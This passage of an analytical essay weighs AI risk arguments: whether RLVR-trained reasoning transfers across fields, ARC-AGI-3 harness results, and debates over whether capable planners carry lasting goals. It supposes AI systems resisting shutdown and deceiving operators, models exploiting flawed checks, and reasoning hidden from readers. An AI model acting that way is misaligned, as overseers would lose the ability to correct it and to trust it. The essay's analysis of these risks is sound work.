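MuZero does separate these parts. One component predicts what follows an action and others predict rewards and evaluate positions, so Hamrick and colleagues could replace the first with a simulator. But the learned model is trained only to predict rewards, values and the program's own choices of action, not what the board will look like. This training does little to preserve information that doesn't affect reward, so the model might forecast badly for a planner with a different goal. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version that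 had to reconstruct what it observed. The overall pattern of results did not change, but they tested this version on the tasks it had trained for and gave it no new goals.

Researchers could easily make the Qwen-3 models end a line on a different rhyme, but the earlier words in the line usually still suited the original rhyme.

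## Does reasoning trained in one field carry over to others?

The networks that planned in chess or Sokoban each worked in a single field, while the argument is about systems that work in many. If Yudkowsky was right that hard problems in different fields draw on the same patterns, a model trained on hard problems in one field should improve in others. Researchers can check this by training a language model on mathematics and then giving it any test that fits in a prompt.

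### How RLVR works

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on problems whose answers a program can check.

The model first writes several solutions to one problem. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program then compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code on some tests, and gives each solution a reward. Finally, the training procedure makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In simplified form, the update is

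θ ← θ + η · (1/N) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where x is the problem, yᵢ is one of the N solutions, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes that solution. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to raise this probability, and η sets the size of the step.

If the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR can therefore reinforce only what the model can already do some of the time.

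Like natural selection, the procedure makes no forecasts and strengthens whatever worked, regardless of how the model reached the answer. The model may become better at searching, recalling facts or checking its own work.

The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce solutions that a person or a stronger model has written.

### The same mathematics training in two models

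Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. In each of 200 updates, each model wrote 16 solutions to each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million solutions per model over the whole training. The researchers then ran 18 tests, most of them outside mathematics. The table gives some of the scores in per cent, before and after training.

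| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (reasoning about actions and plans) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
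| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Qwen's results in programming, planning and science are what the argument predicts. Training on mathematics problems alone raised its planning score by almost 12 points. But Gemma, trained on the same problems, became worse at planning and science. Its score for using tools rose by 9 points, while Qwen's fell by 8. Gemma also learned less mathematics, so it had less to carry over, but that doesn't explain why the two models' scores moved in opposite directions.

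A second version of Qwen trained on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Its CodeContests score rose to 30.2%, and it scored 72.1% on planning. On AIME 2024 it scored 46.2%, compared with 33.1% for the version trained on mathematics alone. Its scores for using tools and following instructions fell further.

Cheng and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model. This raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 to 63.0%, nearly twice what RLVR on mathematics achieved. But its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.4% to 18.8% and its ToolUse score from 30.9% to 4.1%. On two other tests, including one of scientific knowledge, it scored zero. The zeros probably mean the answers were too long or in the wrong form, since a model that still knew some science should get a few questions right. Fine-tuning on the same solutions made Gemma worse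 on every test outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues think solutions by a Qwen model suited another Qwen model better than Gemma.

### How much does the subject matter?

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of automatically checkable problems for this kind of training. It reports gains for models that were each trained on a single category of problem and tested on categories they had not seen.

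| Trained on | Tested on | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 29.1% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 22.3% |
| Logic | Cognition | 13.3% |
| Logic | Graphs | 9.1% |
| Games | Algebra | 21.8% |
| Games | Cognition | 13.1% |

The model trained on games did poorly at the games but gained a lot in algebra. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that it had learned to satisfy constraints, which algebra also requires. It may instead have learned something less specific, such as working in small steps or giving answers in the form that the library's checkers accept. Gains in different fields are also hard to compare because, as *GlyphBench* (2026), which trains language models on games, points out, fields differ in their checkers, their problems and the room they leave for improvement.

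A model may not need to train on mathematics problems to get better at them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared four ways of training one model and tested the results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The untrained model got about 72% right, and the version trained on mathematics with RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) got 79.8%. Another version got 79.2% after training on ordinary chat prompts, with no reference answers and with rewards from a second network that judged the quality of its replies. Better formatting explains little of the improvement, because only 1.8% of the untrained model's answers were correct but badly formatted. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

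This is the broad transfer that Yudkowsky's view predicts, but it also suggests that the training taught the models little mathematics. If training on chat prompts improves mathematics as much as training on mathematics problems does, the models had probably already learned the mathematics from text, and rewarding careful answers to almost any kind of prompt brought it out. Versions with nearly equal mathematics scores differed more in chat, scoring from 64.2 to 79.4 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended replies.

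Studies disagree about programming. According to *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at programming. Training on programming raised scores on most other tests for a model that could already follow instructions, but lowered them on most tests for a model trained only to predict text. Part of that loss occurred because training on code made the answers so rigid in format that the graders could not always find the result.

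*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, found that training Qwen3-8B on mathematics improved its programming, and training it on programming improved its mathematics. The paper attributes this to better reasoning, such as using earlier steps more accurately and taking more care with boundary cases that often break programs, like an empty list. Another possible explanation is that many programming problems contain some algebra or counting.

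Training in one field can also damage ability in another. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 57.66 at the end, and a short period of further mathematics training raised it to 66.04. Reversing a small part of the changes to the network, with no further training, recovered 57.4% of the mathematics ability lost during the question-answering stage. Apparently, most of the lost ability was still in the network, but later changes had interfered with it.

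Such damage can be avoided in at least some settings. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), training a model to build applications left its mathematics, code editing and instruction following stable or slightly better. Yudkowsky's comparison with driving still fits these results badly, because practising on blue cars doesn't make anyone worse at driving red ones. Different fields seem to use some of the same parts of the network, but in different ways.

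Nearly all these models are small by current standards, and their training was short. Larger models trained for longer may share more between fields, as Yudkowsky would expect, but these studies can't confirm it.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

If RLVR only makes a model use its existing abilities more often, we can learn little from gains in other fields about how general reasoning develops. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is mostly what happens. They found that the original model could already produce the solutions it writes after RLVR, and that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as training continues. Copying a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

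Their case relies on Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, and Pass@1024 roughly what it can do at all. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised the Pass@1 of Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model from 15.7% to 33.5% but lowered its Pass@1024 from 90.0% to 83.3%.

That fall amounts to 2 problems out of 30. On AIME 2025, the same model solved 25 problems instead of 23 when given 1,024 attempts at each. Luck can also raise the score, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and blind guessing would find it within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

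The results are clearer for BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen almost always failed. Mathematics training raised its Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1 fell slightly, but its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. So mathematics training led both models to solve planning problems that they had not solved in 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen approached 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question both times. The trained model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used an approach that the original model never used in its 16 attempts at the same question. For example, one programming problem asks where one pattern occurs in a text close to another pattern. The original model compared every pair of occurrences each time. The trained model used binary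 search, which repeatedly halves the search range, in 11 of its 16 attempts.

An approach missing from 16 attempts is not necessarily new to the model. If the original model used binary search in 5% of its attempts, it would still have a 44% chance of never using it in 16.

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which a solver first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In an idealised limit, training leaves only the strategies it favoured most and preserves their relative odds. Suppose a solver picks strategy A for a planning problem 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and training on mathematics favours B and C equally. After training, it will pick B 75% of the time and C 25%. If only C works, the solver has improved from 10% to 25% without any practice at planning. If only A works, it will now fail every time.

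This account explains how the same mathematics training could help one model and hurt another that began with different habits. It assumes a fixed stock of strategies, so it can't show that RLVR never creates new ones. The dispute continues, and the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a direct reply to Yue and colleagues.

### Games without instructions

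Mathematics, programming and planning are all common in the text models learn from, so none of these tests involves a novel domain. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer. It is a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. People can solve all the games.

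According to The Decoder, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The gap in scores was wider when Astra reasoned less. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the Provider Adapter harness.

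OpenAI had made the same point about an earlier model in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6's scores. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI gains from the higher figure, but ARC Prize itself ran both tests of Astra. The Standard figure is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same treatment. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the other harness as proprietary and closed to rival developers.

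The gap also bears on Byrnes's doubt that workers replaced every hour could learn linear algebra from notes. Astra is in a similar position under the Standard harness, where it reached 62.7% with notes alone. It reached nearly 100% when it also kept its reasoning, even though its weights stayed fixed. However, each game's rules are far simpler than linear algebra, so Byrnes could still be right about sciences that take years to build.

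ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who had taken the test. Some outside developers have built the same idea into their scaffolds. Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can have a second program write a runnable model of the game, test it against past play and use it for planning. In July its developers reported a score of 100% on the public games, which anyone can study beforehand.

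This is good evidence for premises 2 and 3. Astra did well in games it had not seen, apparently by predicting the results of its actions and planning with those predictions. A system with only stored responses would have struggled to use fewer actions than people.

It is harder to judge how new the games were. Developers had known the format for months and had 25 public examples, so they could have prepared their models for games of this kind. The games are also closed and deterministic, and ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. On the scale from a new instance to a new field, the games are probably new tasks in a familiar field.

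### Two statements from 2021

Ngo took GPT-3's reasoning as some evidence for his view. He told Yudkowsky that he would be significantly less optimistic if language models could reason only after training in complex reinforcement-learning environments.

That world has not arrived in the form he described. By 2022, researchers could get a model to reason step by step just by prompting it to, and Qwen3-14B-Base solved 75.5% of MATH500 problems before Cheng and colleagues gave it any RLVR. So models first learned to reason from text, as Ngo had hoped. But developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the improvement on hard problems. RLVR on mathematics is a simple environment, because the model writes one answer and gets one reward. Training agents to pursue tasks over many steps is closer to what worried Ngo, so his reason for optimism is now weaker,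 though not refuted.

Yudkowsky did not expect that adding layers alone would lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. When GPT-6 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Whether he is right depends on the definition of AGI. Either way, GPT-6 Astra reasons at length before it acts, so it does not show what larger versions of GPT-3 would have done.

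The evidence supports Yudkowsky's doubt about scaling alone. Models that only predict text, without reasoning before they answer, still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, an older and simpler set of puzzles. Models improved on it when they began to reason at length. But developers changed their methods before anyone had pushed scaling to its limit, so nobody has fully tested his doubt.

His reason, that such training stays too shallow, is less secure. If Yue and colleagues are right that RLVR mostly makes a model use ways of reasoning it had already learned from text, then predicting text had already taught it many of the deeper patterns. If RLVR creates new strategies, as the results on BoxNet may suggest, Yudkowsky's explanation looks better.

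### Does an objective carry over too?

In these experiments, methods such as binary search carried over from one field to another. So did habits about the form of an answer, which helped when graders expected that form and hurt when they didn't. Knowledge carried over where two fields shared content, such as the algebra in programming problems. Persistence probably carried over too, since Cheng and colleagues' models wrote longer solutions as training went on.

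None of these is an objective. A method for searching a list can be used whatever the list is for, and a model that works longer on a problem is still working on the problem in its prompt. In ARC-AGI-3, the objective came from each game, not from the prompt or the model. Astra had to discover what each game rewarded, and it pursued a different objective in the next one.

A model could still have the same objective in every field, to produce whatever passes the check, and RLVR rewards this in all of them. Tests of transfer can't detect this objective, because a model usually has to answer the question to pass the check. When a check has a flaw, a model can pass without answering the question, and some models that learn to exploit such flaws later misbehave in other settings too.

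Some of Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that training can make a model less responsive to the objectives it receives. After mathematics training, Qwen followed instructions less well and was less accurate at refusing harmful requests. Gemma's scores on both tests also fell, but by little more than a point. The models may have lost some of what they had learned earlier, as Ding and colleagues' model lost some of its mathematics, so these results need not mean that they had acquired aims of their own.

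Experiments with changed rules test this more directly, because a new rule changes what counts as success. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on arithmetic and navigation and then changed the written rules or the images. Models trained by reinforcement coped with the changes much better than those trained by imitation, which tended to memorise the old rules. Reinforcement may not explain the whole difference, because *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that better filtering of the training data can narrow it. Either way, the models trained by reinforcement could take a new standard of success from the prompt.

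*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) found a limit to this transfer. Its models, which process both images and text, trained on board games with either standard or inverted rules. When the test used the same rule as training, the models improved, even on games they had not trained on. When the rules differed, training made them worse, whether they had learned by reinforcement or by imitation. The old standard of success had carried over, even though the prompt stated the new one.

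A habit could produce the same result, as it did for the courier with the memorised turns. Training the models on both rules improved their performance on new games under either rule. Unlike training with a single standard of success, it rewards models for reading the rule each time, because the same board can count as a win in one task and a loss in another.

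## Does a capable planner bring its own ends, or can ends be supplied with each task?

A model trained under changing rules learns to look in its prompt for what counts as success. If very capable systems keep doing this, premise 4 is false of them, because each task supplies their ends. Soares thinks that success at long tasks is evidence for premise 4. Most of the arguments about the premise came up in the discussion beneath his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*.

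### Why would a long task need a lasting target?

Suppose a team sets out to build a bridge. The steel arrives late, the river is deeper than the survey showed, and the firm drilling the foundations goes bankrupt. The team has to get past each problem and then return to building the bridge. Soares calls a system with this ability a "generalist wrench-remover", where a wrench is an unexpected obstacle to a plan.

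He treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program shows a little of it, because it steers the game towards checkmate however the opponent moves. The more a system's success depends on making and revising long plans, the more reliably it will steer its environment into particular states.

His warning depends on a further inference. If such a system turns out to pursue neither what its developers trained it for nor what they ask of it, any attempt they make to shut it down is one more obstacle, and the system is very good at removing obstacles.

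This inference depends on premise 4, which claims that a target stays in the system after its users have changed their minds. The bridge example does not support that claim. The builders keep returning to the bridge because they have a contract for it, and next year they may build a school.

### Asking for X and asking for Y

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in a comment on the essay. He considered a system that is good at answering which action would bring about the most X, and thought it unclear whether such a system wants X. He suggested asking it about Y. If it still steers towards X, it wants X in the sense that matters for AI risk. If it answers just as well about Y, it has methods for working out what actions lead to, and its end comes from the question.

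Suppose the courier replaces her map with a satnav. She types in D and misses a turn, and the satnav finds another route. It will do this however often she goes wrong, so in Soares's behaviourist sense it wants to get her to D. When she types in E, it immediately stops directing her to D.

Christiano was among the readers who objected that arguments about AI risk rely on an AI having wants that people cannot control or test. He thought it was "a sleight of hand" to show that an AI wants things as a satnav does and then conclude that it will undermine safety measures, because the two steps use "want" in different senses.

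Another reader made a similar point with chess. A chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing if someone tips over the board. The reader argued that if this planning counts as wanting to win, knowing that a system wants something does little to help us predict what it will do in the real world. If it doesn't count, a system can make long plans without wanting anything. The example is weaker than it looks, because the program cannot represent a person tipping over the board. A system managing a building project would have to represent people who interfere, and could plan around them.

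Christiano did expect more powerful AI systems to want things, but for a different reason. He thought a system that earns high reward in many contexts is likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently accompanied reward in training. On his account, wanting comes from training and general competence and has little to do with the length of the tasks. Each new language model is therefore evidence about whether capable systems want things, and he thought people who had expected AI agents should already have changed their minds somewhat.

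He also asked for a task that AI could not do without wanting things. He was unimpressed by one of Soares's examples, a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, since a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then put hints into the earlier chapters. He suspected that he would get an answer like "go to the moon", and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster. One reader suggested an AI that reliably trades on its own account rather than for a person or company. Such an AI would clearly want whatever it traded for. But it has ends of its own by definition, so the example doesn't show that anything useful requires them.

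### Planning one step at a time

In an earlier comment that a reader quoted, Soares considered "oracles", systems that only answer questions. An oracle can't list its chess moves before the game begins, just as nobody can write down a biologist's every step in advance. When asked for a plan in a complicated world, an oracle can report that it found none, run out of memory and time, offer a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, or ask for fresh observations and recommend one step at a time. The last two responses are useful, but people then have to worry about what the reasoner or the oracle itself pursues.

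Another reader asked why people couldn't just ask again which action is best for achieving X whenever something unexpected happens. This is how the satnav works. The question contains the lasting goal, and whoever repeats the question keeps the project directed at that goal.

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes failed to win a game it was winning because it switched between plans, which shows a weakness of this method. A long task therefore needs a lasting record of the plan as well as the target. But a scaffold can keep that record outside the model, in notes that it shows the model at every step.

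The same reader described a way to train such a system. Suppose developers want an AI that can carry out six-month projects. They could reward only the final result, but that would be very expensive and would give them a single score for about 1,040 hours of work. Or a person could review each hour of work and rate how good the actions seemed for the project, which would give about 1,040 scores. The AI would then be less likely to aim for the outcome six months away and more likely to aim to do whatever the reviewer would approve of.

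The reader conceded that hourly ratings might make the AI less competent, but thought it unclear by how much. The ratings are limited by reviewers' ability to recognise a good step long before it produces results. Reviewers can probably do this in fields that people know well, but they would be much worse at it in a new field, where the argument about AI matters most.

Companies seem to work in a similar way, since a firm can carry out a plan over many years even though most of its employees care mainly about their immediate work. One commenter objected that people throughout a company do want things, because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The first reader agreed but said that these wants need not be long-term, and that the danger depends heavily on how far ahead they reach. Somebody in the firm presumably still has to care about the plan as a whole, but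 with an AI, a person could fill that role.

### Where does the system end?

As with the courier and her dispatcher, whether a system has a lasting end can depend on where one draws its boundary. One commenter applied this to language models. Someone who studied only a model's inputs and outputs might find no worrying wants, while someone who studied the model together with a scaffold that keeps prompting it for the next step might find some. In the commenter's version of the pessimists' case, developers keep giving the combined system more freedom because it completes harder tasks more easily when it is allowed to handle more obstacles by itself. They might end up with a dangerous system even though none of its neural networks ever had goals about the world. The commenter didn't expect this, and thought developers would find other attractive options along the way.

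Among Soares's defenders, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher known for his forecasts, treated control over an AI's wants as a separate question from whether it has them. He said that language models already want things if they have the right training and prompt, especially in a scaffold, and that future systems will be further along the same scale. He agreed that an AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want "would be super safe", but said it would still want things.

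Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought the agents of 2023 were under control because people had designed and understood their prompts and scaffolds, and could read their intermediate goals in their written reasoning. Nobody understood the network, but the long-term aims did not come from it. Greenblatt said this would no longer hold if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that training. Kokotajlo agreed, and said his own research was about systems whose written reasoning no longer reveals their thoughts, for example because they use euphemisms.

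Another reader thought heavy use of reinforcement learning was very likely, because the first people to train their agents this way would visibly benefit. Developers have since added a great deal of it. Greenblatt's reassurance is therefore weaker by his own standard than it was in 2023, though it is unclear whether most of current agents' power comes from this training.

A boundary can also lie inside a model, between the model and the characters it plays. One reader described language models as "far more substrate than they are agents", since a model can play many characters. A character with strong wants might be dangerous during a long task even if a different prompt would have produced a harmless one. This limits what we can learn from Christiano's question about Y, because a model that would pursue Y on request may still be dangerous while it pursues X.

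The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. One critic suggested a plainer essay on how language-model agents already want things and are becoming more common and more competent, which becomes more frightening if they ever want something at odds with people. Kokotajlo replied that he was already telling people almost exactly that.

### Being able to pursue a goal and having one

One commenter thought Soares had confused being able to pursue goals with having a goal. A person can take up almost any goal and work on it for as long as she likes, but her whole life need not serve a single objective. The commenter thought the same could be true of an AI assistant. A search for the best plan can be a subroutine that a program calls when it needs a plan, instead of the loop that runs the whole program.

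Another reader said he could make plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. A defender of Soares replied that this changed the question. The example shows that someone can plan for X without wanting X, which Soares accepts, but not that a planner can want nothing at all, because the reader had his own reasons for joining the discussion. The defender expected an AI that could answer hard and varied questions to have goals too, and thought answering questions was unlikely to be the main one.

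People are good evidence that a capable planner brings its own ends, because anyone who takes on someone else's goal does so for reasons of her own. A courier delivers parcels to any address, but she does it for the pay. Machines are evidence against this view, since the General Problem Solver and satnavs work toward the goals they are given without any such reasons. But these machines are narrow, so the disagreement is about whether a broadly competent AI will resemble them or people.

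Many human wants also come and go without resisting change, one reader noted, though people want food and warmth all their lives. The reader compared the changing wants to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes without a struggle when they aren't. Somebody objected that the owners only want pies as a means to money or status, which they will go on wanting. The reader replied that some wants feel valuable in themselves yet still change with experience, as a Go player's sense of an elegant move does. The reader guessed, without much confidence, that AI systems are more likely to develop wants of this kind than a fixed utility function.

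A system can therefore have ends of its own that change over time. Soares's warning about shutdown depends on ends that last, because a want that fades when it stops being useful gives a system little reason to resist its developers.

### Many motives instead of one

Amodei objected to a different part of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). As he describes the pessimists' case, developers train a model on many tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem and designing a drug, and the model learns to seek power in general because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replied that this assumes a model pursues a single narrow goal in a "clean, consequentialist manner". Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated. Models acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human text. Amodei says researchers believe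 later training mostly selects among these personas and does not give the model a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the goal.

Amodei's position differs from Christiano's because a persona that a model acquired in training is part of the model and comes with it to every task. If Amodei is right, premise 4 may well be true, but models carry a mixture of roughly human ends. The maze-solving model's attraction to keys may be a very small example.

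*On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that uses an explanation by Yudkowsky. Writers on AI risk often imagine a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, which Yudkowsky says is because one want is easier to explain. An AI might instead score 2 points for each paperclip, 3 for each staple and 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock, with a hundred more terms that level off at different rates. He thinks the results would be the same.

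Suppose paperclips and staples add almost nothing to the score after the first million of each, while clocks keep adding to it for much longer. The AI would make a million paperclips and a million staples, then turn everything else into clocks. People would be no better off than if the AI had only one goal instead of three.

The reply is convincing about the number of goals but does not address their kind. Paperclips, staples and clocks are all things an AI could want to exist in the future. Humanlike motivations also include wishes about how one acts, such as keeping a promise, and these can rule out the most effective plan. The traveller who pays her fare has only two wants, but she behaves differently from one who wants only to be in Oxford.

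Zvi argues that power is useful for any goal that does not directly conflict with having it, and that even an AI guided by virtues or rules would conclude that it is good to become more powerful. But he grants that an AI guided by rules might seek power only within its restrictions, which would make it less dangerous than one that seeks power by any means.

He also expects the psychological complexity to disappear as AI advances, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations, and he claims the same happens to people who become very advanced in some field. That may be true within the field, but a chess champion who gives up habits that lose games still keeps her other motives when the game ends. The comparison would support Zvi's conclusion only if greater skill also changed what people care about outside their field.

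Amodei does not think mixed motives make AI safe. A model trained on many stories of machines rebelling might come to expect itself to rebel. Another might conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat everyone else to win. A model could also have a power-hungry personality without any plan for using the power. Some of this behaviour would be coherent and persistent, and some would be destructive. He considers misalignment a real risk, but does not think anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable, or even probable.

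### Have models come to want more?

AI systems now complete much longer tasks than they did when Soares wrote. Amodei recalls that three years before his essay, AI could barely write a line of code. By January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their programming to it. He also says that models stay coherent for longer as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it.

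Soares predicted this, in his sense of "wanting". An agent that spends hours on a program meets failing tests, missing files and instructions it has misread, and it has to return to the job after each one. Soares had said that the shortfall in both planning and wanting was a matter of degree and was already shrinking.

Success on long tasks is weaker evidence for premise 4, because it shows that the system kept to an objective somebody supplied. A system with a strong objective of its own would presumably sometimes abandon the task to pursue that objective, unless the two coincided. A better test than lengthening the task would be to replace it halfway through and see whether the system drops the original.

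One commenter on Soares's essay expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that would win at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookshop. The judges would be people who did not know which novel was which, or language models that usually agreed with such people. If that happened, the commenter was 85% confident that AIs that were still basically tools, like GPT-4, could do it, which makes the chance of both about 60%.

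The deadline has passed, but the outcome could not have settled the dispute. Although a blind contest could decide the part about novels, another reader pointed out at the time that the disagreement was about what it means to be as tool-like as GPT-4, which the commenter had not defined. A third reader thought a good definition would need substantial scientific progress, because nobody can yet say precisely why some pieces of matter seem to want things and others don't.

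The commenter's general expectation has held up reasonably well. GPT-6 Astra took a different objective from each game in ARC-AGI-3 and planned towards it, which is how a planner without lasting goals would behave. A planner with a lasting goal of its own might do the same if playing the games well served that goal.

### How long does a supplied objective last?

Soares's argument supports only the conclusion that, if a system completes long tasks in a surprising world, something has to retain the target until the task is finished. That could be the model, its notes, the scaffold or a person who keeps asking the same question. The argument does not require the target to outlast the task. Even a satnav fits, on a small scale, Soares's observation that systems which do long tasks behave as if they want things.

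But the difference between a supplied and a carried objective matters less as tasks get longer. The courier pursues a destination for a few minutes, while an AI told to make a company profitable within five years returns to that objective for five years. During that time, people who want to stop it are in its way, as in Soares's warning. The pessimists' case, as Amodei describes it, also allows for this, since a model might have no lasting desire for power and still reason about every task in a way that leads it to seek power.

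A goal supplied in a prompt is safe only if the user can withdraw it. A satnav accepts a new destination at any time, but a building firm with a signed contract may refuse to stop halfway through a bridge, even though the client chose the project. Both can return to their goal after an obstacle, so an AI's ability to do long tasks does not determine how it would respond to changed instructions. That depends on whether its training rewarded it for finishing what it had started or for doing what the user now wants.

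## Why might abilities spread to new domains while the intended goals do not?

Soares expects that rewarding an AI for doing what its users now want will go well for a while. He worries about the moment when the AI becomes able to work far outside its training, which he named the sharp left turn in *A central AI alignment problem*, an essay from June 2022. He guesses that one team's AI will at some point generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific training for its most impressive feats. Humans likewise reached the Moon without first being bred for generations to be better rocket engineers. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* similarly defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though natural selection never favoured them for it.

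Soares predicts that an AI's good behaviour will not spread along with its skill. He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AI systems in many video games and simulations to pursue goals that the operators describe in English. The systems let certain characters remove them from a game, don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any other kind. The team concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities spread to new fields. Its training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely still works there, but its training to accept shutdown does not. The system now aims to avoid shutdown, and will deceive its operators if that helps.

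### The free parameter

Soares has to explain why abilities last when the intended goals do not, since the same sort of training taught both. He says that good capabilities form something like an "attractor well", a state that many different starting points lead to, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Many training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because the same logic underlies all of them. But the well leaves open what the system optimises for, which Soares calls a "free parameter". He knows of no equally strong pull towards the objective that developers prefer.

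Yudkowsky had made a similar argument earlier that month in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. If a system has a false belief or a bad method of forming beliefs, its predictions fail and training corrects the problem. But an objective that matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere causes no mistakes in training, so training doesn't correct it.

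For example, a delivery firm might pay its couriers for each signature they bring back. One courier wants parcels to reach the customers, and another wants signatures. They behave identically in a town where only customers sign. Then the firm sends both to a city where neighbours and doormen will sign for anything. Both couriers have outdated maps, which they correct whenever they meet a closed road. The second courier also starts leaving parcels with whoever signs first. She earns as much as before, so nothing she meets in the city gives her a reason to stop. In the formula u(f(s, p)), experience in the city corrects errors in the forecasts f but doesn't change the ranking u.

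*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, applies this to a system already at work. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. It uses a wrong logarithm while modelling a suspension bridge, sees that the results make no sense, and traces the error. Suppose it has also learned from its raters to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this desire too, but it will judge it by what it currently wants, and may well keep it.

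The essay adds that many kinds of training would make a model more skilled, but few would give it human values. A developer who meant to train a model on weather data but loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still get a more knowledgeable model. A model with exactly the right values might not score best in training, because it would sometimes decline to tell its raters what they wanted to hear.

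This contrast between beliefs and goals is real but less sharp than it sounds. Results correct a forecast only when they arrive soon enough and the forecaster can recognise them, which is why Kahneman and Klein distrust the intuitions of experts on world politics. Goals also get some correction, since customers who never receive their parcels will complain. But that correction comes from people, so it lasts only while they are watching and the system responds to them.

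### Two claims that need separate support

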